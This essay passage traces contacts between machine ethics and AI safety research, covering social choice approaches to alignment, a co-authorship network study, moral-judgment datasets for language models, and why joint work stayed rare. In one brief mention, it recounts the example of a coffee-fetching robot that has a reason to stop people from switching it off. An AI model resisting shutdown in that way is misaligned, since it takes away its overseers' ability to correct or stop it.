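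The second half of this exchange is less attractive than the first. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and anyone who agrees with him has little use for the forecasts. The argument also shows only that the two sets of problems are connected, not how much time either group should spend on the other's.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four things, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI systems are, how soon their effects occur, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. For example, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had defined long-term concerns partly as less certain ones, but a distant effect can be fairly predictable.

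According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, this confusion leads people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superintelligence was not a threat because it was not coming soon, but Bostrom's argument for taking the threat seriously did not depend on its coming soon. The labels also leave out some subjects, such as the lasting effects of AI systems already in use. For example, a biased algorithm could entrench inequality for generations without becoming more intelligent.

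Prunkl and Whittlestone's four scales improve on a division into two camps, but clearer terms do not remove the conflict. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought much of it came from a real choice between problems that might be extreme and problems that are well understood. The scales also do not separate machine ethics from value alignment. If Russell and the Andersons each designed a robot to bring medicine to patients next year, the two robots would have the same position on all four scales, even if Russell's learned the patient's preferences and the Andersons' reasoned about its duties.

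### Whose values a machine should follow

Baum's other paper, *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), directly addresses ideas from machine ethics and AI safety. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to follow what people would want if they were better informed, and Wallach and Allen had described machines that learn morality from the bottom up. Baum observed that both approaches are forms of social choice because they combine many people's views.

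One attraction of this approach is that designers do not seem to impose their own ethics on everyone else. Baum argued that they cannot avoid doing so, because they must first settle three questions:

- Whose views count? A self-driving car that learns only from its passengers may drive fast and pollute more, at everyone else's expense. Baum cited a study in which the way engineers programmed such cars changed their energy efficiency by 13%.
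- How does the machine find out what those views are? Cows cannot answer a survey and future people do not exist yet, so if they count, somebody has to speak for them.
- How does it combine the views? Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it most, and a vocal minority soon taught it to be obscene.

The machine cannot answer these questions by consulting society, because it would first need to know whom to consult. Baum compared this to women's suffrage in the United States, where men voted on whether women could vote. He concluded that the answers to these questions can matter more than whether a machine learns its ethics from society or its designers choose an ethical theory for it.

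But he also conceded that social choice may reduce how far designers impose their own views. That is a large benefit if a few companies control very powerful machines. Conitzer and colleagues accept that designers must make these choices, and argue that this is why they need social choice theory. In an example from their paper, 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
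|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known voting rules produce three different winners:

- The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers those votes. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
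- Ranked pairs compares two options at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. This is a circle, so the rule ignores the narrowest result, and B wins.

The example supports Baum's claim that society has no single view for a machine to discover. The choice of rule for combining people's views can still matter. Companies that train chatbots on people's ratings already combine conflicting opinions, often without examining how. Social choice theorists can at least tell these companies what faults each rule has.

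Baum's comparison also leaves out part of machine ethics. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (a different researcher) and Marija Slavkovik point out that machine ethicists typically combine moral considerations, while value alignment researchers tend to combine different people's views. MedEthEx, for example, weighed three duties towards one patient rather than votes from the public.

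Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, tried to connect the technical and moral sides of AI alignment in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He cited Moor, Allen, Wallach and Vallor as well as Russell and Yudkowsky, and thanked both Vallor and Bostrom for advice. Of the papers on cooperation, his comes closest to describing how machine ethicists and safety researchers could divide the work.

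Gabriel questioned the idea that engineers can solve alignment first and later add whatever values people choose. A system trained by reinforcement learning maximises reward, much as a utilitarian maximises happiness. It may be harder to make such a system respect rights, which forbid some actions however good the total result. The choice of technique may therefore limit the choice of values, so engineers and philosophers need to work on both together.

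He then distinguished six things a machine could follow. Suppose a smoker who is trying to quit tells an assistant to keep cigarettes in the house:

| The assistant follows | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Fill the house with cigarettes |
| Intentions | Buy a normal supply of the usual brand |
| Preferences shown by behaviour | Buy more whenever the smoker smokes more |
| Informed preferences | Buy none, if the smoker would choose that after clear thought |
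| Interests | Buy none, because smoking is harmful |
| Moral values | Weigh the smoker's health, freedom to choose and effect on others |

Gabriel preferred the last option because moral principles can take account of all the others. But people disagree about morality, and he thought it would be wrong to impose even a true theory on those who reasonably reject it. He therefore wanted principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. Such principles might come from existing agreement, for example on human rights; from asking what rules people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or position in society; or from discussion and a vote. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* later developed this proposal and pointed to early attempts to collect principles from representative groups of the public.

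Someone still has to decide who takes part in a fair procedure and which beliefs count as reasonable, so Baum's questions still apply. Gabriel acknowledged that voting on the principles could raise the same problem again. He also admitted that talk of a consensus on AI principles "may be premature", because people can agree on a word like "fairness" and mean different things by it. Even if people truly agreed, a robot told to respect human dignity would still have to decide what that requires when a frightened patient refuses medicine, which is the kind of case the Andersons had started with.

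## What remained of the contacts after 2020

After 2020, AI safety and AI ethics researchers still wrote mostly with colleagues in their own field. Language models revived many of the questions machine ethicists had asked, but the researchers who pursued those questions took most of their methods from outside machine ethics. The clearest exception was research on how to combine people's judgments, where Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell became co-authors.

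### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "corrigibility", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers, and each one got a score:

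safety terms found / (safety terms found + ethics terms found)

A paper with a score of 1 counted as pure safety, one with a score of 0 as pure ethics, and one with any score in between as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. Authors were labelled the same way, using the combined scores of their papers.

Roytburg and Miller then linked any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper in the collection. They found that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same field. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, roughly half of the links would have done so.

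The method probably exaggerates the divide, because it uses the same papers to classify researchers and to identify collaborations. If a machine ethicist and a safety researcher write two papers together on reward hacking, and neither has any other paper in the collection, both count as safety researchers and their work counts as a collaboration within safety.

It is also unclear what happened to the mixed authors, who made up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety authors had 73.5% of their links with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2% with other ethics authors. These figures fit the overall one only if there is no third group. For example, there could be 100 links within safety, 77 within ethics and 36 between them:

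all links: (100 + 77) / 213 = 83%

safety authors: 100 / 136 = 74%

ethics authors: 77 / 113 = 68%

Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to one side, and they do not say which. If they left the mixed authors out, the 83% excludes the people most likely to have worked across the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller's abstract says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. In the paper itself, this figure is for the top 5% of authors, ranked by number of co-authors. This group lies on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Such a high share is unsurprising, because well-connected people lie on most short routes through any network. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network but shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still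 86.4%.

To see how fragile the connections were, they deleted the authors with the most co-authors and measured the network again:

| Authors removed | Links within one field | Routes through the top 5% | Same, with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% |

The network is more divided without its best-connected authors, so they probably do more than their share of the work across fields. Roytburg and Miller also wrote that the connections collapse much faster than they would in a randomised network. The last two columns do not support this, since they fall at almost the same rate.

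The two fields were also not far apart. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The study is good evidence that researchers prefer to work with people in their own field, and weaker evidence that the connection between the fields depends on a few people.

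### Evidence on machine ethics itself

Roytburg and Miller compared AI safety with AI ethics as a whole, so their results apply to machine ethics only indirectly. "Machine ethics" was one of their 102 ethics terms, alongside facial recognition, copyright and job automation. They did not cover journals, where many philosophers publish. Their collection starts in 2020, so it cannot show whether the meetings of the previous five years had brought researchers in the two fields closer together.

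In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,550 papers by subject rather than by author. Ethics and safety papers both covered transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and safety papers more with risks from more capable systems.

They took the ethics papers from AIES and from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and most of the safety papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They treated AIES, once a possible shared venue, as one of the two main conferences for AI ethics, and found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety.

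The term "compartmentalized coexistence" has been used for groups that share conferences or standards meetings but talk past one another. One example is the IEEE guide, which has separate chapters on values and AGI.

Nobody seems to have measured joint papers or citations between machine ethics and AI safety. The closest evidence is researchers' own accounts of the relationship, which disagree. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) describes "largely independent trajectories" that have recently begun to meet in value alignment, as alignment researchers find that they need a fuller account of morality. Vishwanath and Slavkovik found that people often used the two fields' names interchangeably, but called alignment's connection with ethics "rather weak". They also reported that machine ethicists were using machine learning much more than before, which brought their methods closer to those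 of alignment researchers.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) points out that machine ethicists would count any machine aligned with human values as an artificial moral agent, while alignment researchers do not think of themselves as building such agents.

Researchers in machine ethics and AI safety show some interest in each other's fields. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) urges builders of moral agents to take account of the requirements of AI safety. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of alignment research, cites a survey of artificial moral agents and a paper on virtue ethics for computers.

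*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) gives two reasons for rejecting artificial moral agents as a solution to value alignment. Such agents might need something like consciousness, which nobody knows how to build, and an autonomous moral agent might not share human values anyway. The first reason applies only to what James Moor called full ethical agents, which he had advised the field not to aim for. Value alignment researchers had raised the second at the Hastings Center workshops, and it is still a serious worry.

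### Moral judgment in language models

Early machine ethics programs could not pick out the morally relevant facts from a description of a situation, so people had to supply them. Language models made it possible to try this with ordinary text. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. In one example, the model must judge whether someone can reasonably refuse to walk a dog because it had a walk half an hour ago. Paid workers wrote most of the examples, and the team discarded those on which people disagreed. The best model they tested got 71% right on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder one, compared with 24% for random guessing.

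For well-being, the models learned a utility function U from pairs of situations. The formula is equivalent to the one the Duke team had used for kidney patients:

probability that A is more pleasant than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

One model gave winning $100,000 a utility of 15.2 and winning $101,000 a utility of 14.9, which implies a 57% chance that the smaller prize is more pleasant. The same model rated the death of everyone on Earth as better than a bad car accident. Such errors might be tolerable in a chatbot, but a powerful system that tried to maximise this utility function would be extremely dangerous.

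Hendrycks and colleagues called their subject machine ethics and cited Moor, but their main text mentions neither the Andersons nor Wallach and Allen. They drew directly on philosophers such as Aristotle, Kant and W. D. Ross. The Andersons had already written a program based on Ross's theory of conflicting duties. Hendrycks and colleagues took the formula from a 2005 paper on ranking, not from the kidney study.

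The project's ties to AI safety were closer. The team discussed the example of a coffee-fetching robot that has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety research, funded the dataset. One member, Andrew Critch, had attended the Hastings Center project. This may have influenced him, though there is no sign of it in the paper.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented Delphi, a program trained on 1.7 million judgments to give moral verdicts on everyday situations. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It gave the accepted answer in 92.8% of new cases, compared with 60.2% for the general-purpose language model GPT-3. The public sent it more than four million queries, which exposed its biases.

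Delphi owed more to earlier machine ethics than ETHICS did. The paper has a section on the field and cites Wallach and Allen as well as Francesca Rossi. It also cites work on harmless planning that Oren Etzioni, one of its authors, did with Daniel Weld in the 1990s. But the team took its theory from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that ethics had to use people's judgments about cases to correct abstract principles, and principles of justice to correct popular judgments.

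Delphi learns only from judgments, an approach Marcello Guarini had already found insufficient with a much smaller network. Vishwanath and Slavkovik quote a later criticism that Delphi's creators relied on Rawls but left out what he meant by justice. However, Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as only a first step.

Written constitutions brought explicit principles back. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in 2022, and Conitzer and colleagues summarise how it works:

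1. People write a list of principles, the constitution.
2. A language model answers a request, then repeatedly revises its answer to fit one principle after another.
3. The developers train the model on the final versions.
4. Another model compares pairs of answers in the light of the principles, and its choices become the reward for further training.

Machine ethicists would call this a hybrid approach, because people choose the principles and the model learns how to apply them. Unlike MedEthEx, a language model can also itself assess from a written description whether a patient's refusal was autonomous. But its assessment may be wrong, and there is no short list of scores to check.

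Bai and colleagues wrote that they had chosen their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way", which suggests that they did not start from a theory of machine ethics. Two of them had taken part in the earlier contacts. Dario Amodei had helped review the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, and Amanda Askell had shared a panel with Joshua Greene in 2019. This does not show that either took the idea from machine ethicists.

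### From verdicts to reasons

By 2025, researchers were asking whether a model that gives good moral answers has good reasons for them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) credits Haas and colleagues with distinguishing moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for appropriate reasons). ETHICS mainly tests performance, and a model might produce acceptable answers by imitating moral reasoning without any stable commitments.

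In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) proposed a five-part test of moral competence: noticing what is morally relevant, judging how important it is, connecting it to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgment, and recognising when information is missing. ETHICS could not test the last part, because its designers assumed that each description contained everything relevant. For example, a competent model told only that a patient had refused a tablet would ask whether the patient was confused and how dangerous it was to miss the dose.

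The results are disputed. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) used 1,000 short scenarios to test whether eight models could identify morally relevant features, and reached a more optimistic conclusion than some earlier work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports two difficulties. A moral judgment can depend on many interacting considerations, and a model may produce answers from several incompatible moral viewpoints instead of having one of its own. If moral competence also requires concern for others and responsibility for one's actions, current models do not have it.

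Machine ethicists were debating whether a machine's reasons matter long before the newer research, including at Dagstuhl and the Hastings workshops, but that research seems to have drawn mostly on other sources. Kilov and colleagues based their test on philosophical work about moral skill, and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* starts from recent tests of language models. At least one paper has a likely connection to the earlier meetings. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* cites a 2020 work by Peter Railton on moral sensitivity, probably his chapter in the book that came out of the New York conference.

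### Social choice and alignment

The 2024 paper on social choice by Conitzer, Russell and ten others is the best candidate for a lasting result of the contacts. Open Philanthropy, which had added more than $1 million to the 2015 grants, paid for the workshop that led to it, and Russell's centre gave further support. The paper also cites the Duke research's kidney study and its later work on how people become indecisive when their answers have moral consequences.

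A paper by Conitzer and colleagues applies voting theory to the way companies train chatbots. In one example, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, its supporters split, 26% for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Chatbots often produce several nearly identical answers, so the same could happen when people rate them. The paper points out that some standard training methods in effect use the Borda count, which handles such duplicates badly.

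Another example concerns an answer that a chatbot should give only if it is both safe and helpful:

| Evaluator | Safe? | Helpful? | Give the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each evaluator is consistent, but their majority judgments are not. A company would release the answer if it based its decision on the majority votes in the first two columns, but would withhold it if it used the majority vote in the last column.

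The paper by Conitzer and colleagues comes closest to machine ethics when it suggests that the "voters" could be ethical principles instead of people, citing the 2016 paper by Greene, Rossi and colleagues. Evaluators would explain their preferences by scoring each answer against a fixed list of principles. The system would learn to apply each principle separately, and then learn how to combine the results. MedEthEx had done something similar with three medical duties. The paper offers this only as a possible design and is mostly about combining people's preferences.

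Work on the subject has continued. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research that uses voting theory to find faults in training methods and to design fairer ones. Safety researchers took up the Duke team's interest in combining moral judgments, but much less of the machine ethicists' work on how a machine should reason about right and wrong.

### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

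The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) comes closest to being a joint institution, though machine ethics is only a small part of what it covers. According to CDAC Network, one of its affiliates, it grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Russell chaired the steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a nonprofit in November 2024.

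SRI's *The path to safe, ethical AI* lists Gillian Hadfield, who had co-chaired the AIES programme in 2019, as a panellist at the association's first conference in February 2025. ICT4Peace lists talks by the safety advocates Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and by Kate Crawford, who studies the social and political effects of AI. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference in 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*.

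The Future of Life Institute, one of the original funders, has also recommended a grant to the association. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) lists the amount as $1.95 million for general support, nearly three times what the institute awarded to its three machine ethics projects in 2015.

Roytburg and Miller published the final version of their study in the proceedings of the second conference. They praised the association for trying to unite the fields, but observed that even its call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They proposed sessions that would require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both sides.

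## Explanations for the lack of lasting collaboration

Nobody seems to have asked the people at these meetings why so few of them went on to work together, so any explanation has to rest on what they did and wrote. One test of an explanation is whether it fits both the many contacts that led to no joint research and the few that did, above all those behind the paper that followed the Dagstuhl seminar and the 2024 paper on social choice by Conitzer, Russell and others.

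### Money and careers

Short funding does not seem to explain the lack of lasting collaboration. If it did, joint research should have started during the grants and stopped when they ended, but none had started when the Future of Life Institute let its machine ethics grants lapse. Conitzer's and Rossi's teams published throughout their grants without any known co-author from AI safety, and both continued working on the same subjects afterwards.

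The purpose of the money probably mattered more than how long it lasted. Wallach's $180,000 paid for meetings. If he had spent all of it on the three workshops, it would have come to about $2,400 for each of the 75 places, which might cover a flight and a hotel but not research time. But Open Philanthropy's money for the 2023 workshop on social choice also paid for a meeting, and a joint paper followed the next year. That workshop started from a defined technical subject, which may explain the difference better than the money does. Russell, Conitzer and Rossi all had salaries and met repeatedly between 2016 and 2018, so they could have written a theoretical paper together at little cost.

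Wallach and colleagues also blamed universities, which in their view give "lip service" to interdisciplinary work but reward few people for doing it. Such work therefore often falls to older scholars with tenure. The organisers invited a few promising young researchers to the workshops, but admitted this was symbolic. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) reported that the most prestigious AI conferences and journals published little on ethics, which gave computer scientists another reason to avoid the subject.

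Career concerns do not seem to have been the main obstacle, however. Many people at the workshops had secure jobs, but they did not collaborate more than others. Staff at MIRI did not need tenure. Universities also supported other ambitious work across disciplines, including the Duke team's.

Carla Gomes and Bart Selman's essay for the Hastings report described another example, their work with ecologists, economists and civil engineers on plans for about 300 new dams in the Amazon basin. Their program looks for plans that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. It weighs energy, the movement of fish and boats, sediment flow and earthquake risk across about five million stretches of river, and gets within 5% of the best possible set of plans. Selman co-chaired the Hastings workshops, so at least one of the organisers knew how to make such a project succeed at a university.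 Career incentives may explain why few doctoral students took up work connecting machine ethics and AI safety, but they explain little about why few professors did.

### The disagreement about superintelligence

People who disagreed about AGI would have had trouble agreeing on what research was worth doing. Two of the three tensions that Wallach and colleagues identify in the workshops were about whether AGI deserved attention at all and whether work on present-day systems would help make it safe. A few of the participants who worried about AGI doubted that it would. To them, building a robot that handled a patient's refusal well would have had little value as safety research. The disagreement also affected funding, since the 2018 grants were only for research relevant to AGI.

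AI safety was also separate from safety engineering, whose practitioners set requirements for a real system, such as a self-driving car, and collect evidence that it meets them. In *A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020), Francis Rhys Ward, who had worked on assuring autonomous systems and was about to start a doctorate in AI, urged the two fields to learn from each other. They had different machines in mind, which can explain the gap between them, although they also used different methods. A dislike of ethics cannot explain it, because neither field depends on moral philosophy.

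In practice, nearly everyone was studying simple systems, which weakens this explanation. Russell's group illustrated its theory with paperclips and staples, and Conitzer's studied eight kinds of kidney patient. Wallach told the Future of Life Institute in November 2019 that the first value alignment experiments were, in effect, machine ethics experiments. He thought both fields had done things in the wrong order and had little working software. A machine ethicist and a safety researcher could have run a value alignment experiment together without agreeing about how AI would develop over the next fifty years.

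Later events fit this explanation fairly well. Chatbots gave researchers something to study that mattered whether or not superintelligence was coming. The social choice paper is about chatbots, so Conitzer and Russell could write it without first agreeing about the distant future.

### Methods and tools

Charisi and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the kind of machine ethics engineers can build depends on the kind of AI they use. Top-down ethics suits symbolic AI, in which a program reasons with explicit statements and rules, while bottom-up ethics suits statistical methods and machine learning. As deep learning became the dominant approach in AI, logical rules became harder to connect to the systems people were building.

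The timing of machine ethicists' interest in reinforcement learning may help explain the lack of lasting collaboration. Russell's group worked with reinforcement learning from the start of its contacts with machine ethicists. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) report in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* that machine ethicists began using it in larger numbers only in recent years, and that reviews of the field up to 2020 tended to omit such work.

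Safety researchers would also have found little in machine ethics to build on directly. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020) surveyed about fifty attempts to put ethics into a machine and found that researchers usually sketched an idea without fully implementing it, and rarely released their code. There was also no agreed way to tell whether a system worked. Researchers could compare its verdicts with public opinion, expert judgment or the law, but each of these standards has problems. The public has been badly wrong before, for example about slavery, and experts disagree with one another. Most everyday lies are legal, so a machine could routinely deceive its owner and still meet a legal standard.

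Vishwanath and colleagues found the same problem in the newer work. Few teams used each other's tests, and most compared their program with one that had no ethics, so the results did not show which approach to ethics was better. The tests included a game in which an agent plays a vegan Pac-Man who must not eat the ghosts, and another in which an agent must take rubbish to a bin without throwing it at other agents.

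Researchers could still combine the two fields' methods. Vishwanath and colleagues list seven papers that used inverse reinforcement learning or a variant of it for machine ethics, and the Tufts group had combined this technique with explicit norms. Older methods also remained in use alongside deep learning. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) describes recent attempts at ethical reasoning with answer set programming, in which a programmer states a problem as logical rules and a computer searches for solutions that satisfy them.

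Having the same tools makes joint work easier, but evidently doesn't give researchers a reason to do it. Collaboration did not become common after machine ethicists adopted reinforcement learning, which suggests that methods were not the main barrier. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes this research as having partly diverged from traditional machine ethics, and its appeal for attention to AI safety suggests that the gap remained in 2025. Vishwanath and colleagues call machine ethics "not very precisely positioned" in relation to alignment.

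### Bias, transparency and governance

Algorithmic bias was an urgent subject with real victims that anyone trained in ethics could work on. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) describes the institutions that developed around it and related concerns: ethics in computing courses, compulsory social impact statements at major AI conferences, and ethics boards and research teams at large technology companies. Machine ethics offered young philosophers no similarly urgent subject or comparable institutions.

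Several people changed direction. Daniel Weld moved to work on explaining AI systems, Alan Winfield on a transparency standard, and Rossi on AI ethics in general at IBM, though she continued to study moral preferences.

The dates are a problem for the explanation that bias research drew people away from joint projects. *Whose fairness?* (2026) analyses 692 papers on bias and fairness in AI. Annual output grew slowly from 2015 to 53 papers in 2021, then jumped to 145 in 2023 and reached 156 in 2025. These papers are a sample, so they are better evidence of when the field grew than of how large it was, and attention can move before publications do. Even so, most of the growth came after the Hastings workshops and the first three AIES conferences, and in 2016 nobody had started any joint projects for bias research to draw people away from.

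It probably did more damage to the prospect of a shared venue. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers at AIES and FAccT concentrate heavily on discrimination, toxicity and exclusion. A machine ethicist and a safety researcher could still publish at AIES, but fewer of the other attendees would be working on their problem. Machine ethicists also became part of a larger quarrel between AI ethics and alignment. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists machine ethics among the roots of AI ethics, and says the ethics and alignment communities come from different disciplines and cultures and in many cases have little substantive contact. The Andersons had little in common with critics of facial recognition, but anyone who divided researchers into those two camps would have grouped them together.

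The organisers' turn to governance is an even weaker explanation. The workshops had produced no joint technical projects for Wallach to abandon when he turned to planning his congress. His interest in governance also predated the workshops. He told the Future of Life Institute that governance, machine ethics and bioethics had all been part of his work from the beginning. Russell, Conitzer and Vallor could also have written a joint paper without him.

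Slow technical progress may even have caused the turn to governance, rather than the reverse. In the same interview, Wallach said he was still waiting for "great implementation breakthroughs" in machine ethics and value alignment. An organiser who sees technical work stall, and who has many people willing to help with governance, has good reason to shift focus. By January 2022, Wallach also had doubts about his own discipline. He said on a Carnegie Council podcast (2022) that he and Vallor had both expressed concern that ethical philosophy was inadequate for the issues AI raised.

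### Agreement on wording

Wallach counted more than 53 lists of AI principles by late 2019. People can agree on a principle without agreeing on any research. Rossi and Yampolskiy could both sign the Asilomar principles while meaning different things, and the IEEE's committees could each write a chapter without responding to the others. If such agreement replaced a shared research problem, there should be many joint statements and few joint papers, and those few papers should come from people who did share a problem.

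Participants in the Hastings workshops had no test that both sides accepted for whether a machine respected a patient's dignity. The social choice paper, by contrast, addresses a specific question, how to combine conflicting judgments of a chatbot's answers, and has tests that both sides accept. Anyone can check whether adding a duplicate option changes a voting rule's winner, whatever they think about superintelligence or virtue. The Amazon project had the same advantage, since an ecologist and a computer scientist can both check how much energy a plan produces and which stretches of river it blocks.

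The Dagstuhl paper fits this explanation less well, because it is a survey written jointly by people who shared a broad subject but no single problem with an agreed test.

One objection is that "they had no shared research problem" comes close to restating that they did no shared research. The explanation has to cover why they didn't find a problem. The third Hastings workshop's case of the digital assistants suited both fields, but no joint project followed, so a shared problem was not enough. Probably someone also had to turn it into a task with a measurable result and be responsible for finishing it. A joint research grant would have forced the applicants to do both, which is the best argument that funding was partly to blame.

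### Disciplinary capture

Stenseke (2022), in *Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines*, seeks to explain why such collaborations go wrong even when people want them. Machine ethics includes philosophical work on what machines ought to do and which ones people ought to build, and engineering work on what kind of morality a computer can have. Stenseke argues that when philosophers and engineers work together, one side's standards may take over, a problem he calls "disciplinary capture", using a term from earlier work by Brister.

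When engineers take over a project, the main risk is what Stenseke calls computational simplification, in which the team replaces a rich moral idea with whatever part of it a computer can calculate. Computer scientists expect a project to end in a working system and an experiment, so the philosopher can only comment on the possible consequences of a system the team has already decided to build. Stenseke points out that 28 of the 50 systems surveyed by Tolmeijer et al. used theories based on duties, consequences or both. Programmers find these theories easiest to use because a duty resembles an "if–then" instruction and good consequences resemble a reward to maximise.

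When philosophers dominate the field, they may insist on concepts that nobody can turn into code, which Stenseke calls conceptual obfuscation. They may also act as gatekeepers, arguing that a machine cannot be moral because it lacks some quality, such as consciousness, that no computation could supply.

Stenseke was writing about disputes within machine ethics, but his account also fits much of the field's contact with AI safety. On that account, Wallach's example of a utility function with 100,000 inputs would count as capture by the engineers. Wallach recalled that he and Moor were "backbenchers" in Puerto Rico. Technologists sometimes told ethicists that ethicists could not say what was right or wrong anyway, and Wallach saw arrogance on both sides. Conversely, Wallach and Vallor's proposal that machines should have embodied virtue gave engineers very little they could program.

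However, capture alone does not explain the absence of joint work, because both sides can still work on a project that one of them has captured. The kidney study is a clear case of computational simplification, but a philosopher and a neuroscientist helped produce it. At the Hastings workshops, neither side was in a position to capture the other. Perhaps each saw what it would have to give up and preferred to keep its own agenda. This is plausible, but no participant is on record as giving it as a reason.

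As a remedy, Stenseke proposes that researchers state the assumptions their discipline takes for granted, such as what counts as a result, and compare them before they start. The first Hastings workshop did something similar by having experts explain their fields to each other. Participants reported understanding each other better but did not start joint projects, so misunderstanding can only have been part of the problem.

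### Coexistence and bridging

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which people deal with the tension between AI ethics and AI safety. They had recent disputes in mind, but the earlier contacts between machine ethics and AI safety include something like each of them:

| Way of dealing with the tension | What people do | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Yampolskiy and Fox calling attempts to build moral agents misguided, though they also gave arguments |
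| Disengagement | Avoid the disagreement | Allen, Wallach and Smit setting aside robot takeovers because they were not "futurists" |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share a venue but pursue separate agendas | The separate chapters of the IEEE guide |
| Critical bridging | State the disagreement openly and work together where possible | The 2024 social choice paper |

Critical bridging has three parts: structured disagreement, a shared definition of the problem, and joint institutional work. The second Hastings workshop had a good deal of structured disagreement but lacked the other two parts. Asilomar had even less, since its voting rule removed disagreements from the final text. Liao's book included both sides of the argument but apparently no replies.

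These categories describe what happened better than they explain it. A shared venue can hide the lack of joint work, because participants can count the meeting itself as progress. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of papers and deliberately left out funding and the sociology of the two communities, which they thought might be the main causes of the worst conflicts. Their study therefore cannot show why one meeting led to bridging and another only to coexistence.

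### Did collaboration last under other names?

A search for only "machine ethics" and "AI safety" may miss joint work that uses neither label. Vishwanath and colleagues had to include "value alignment" among their search terms because researchers used it interchangeably with "machine ethics" and "artificial morality". Safety researchers also continued to work on questions that machine ethicists had asked. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an agenda for preventing human extinction, includes "human-compatible ethics learning" among its research directions. In case nobody finds a way to teach machines human values beyond preferences, it suggests discovering principles of cooperation from scratch and testing whether they are enough for machines to cooperate with people. Machine ethicists would recognise this as a bottom-up approach.

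*Safetywashing* (2024) discusses machine ethics as a possible area of AI safety. It cites a common division of value alignment into control, which is about whether people can put values into a machine, and machine ethics, which is about what those values should be. Safety researchers therefore still used the name, but its meaning had changed. Moor and the Andersons had wanted to build machines that could apply values to new situations, which belongs to neither part of this division.

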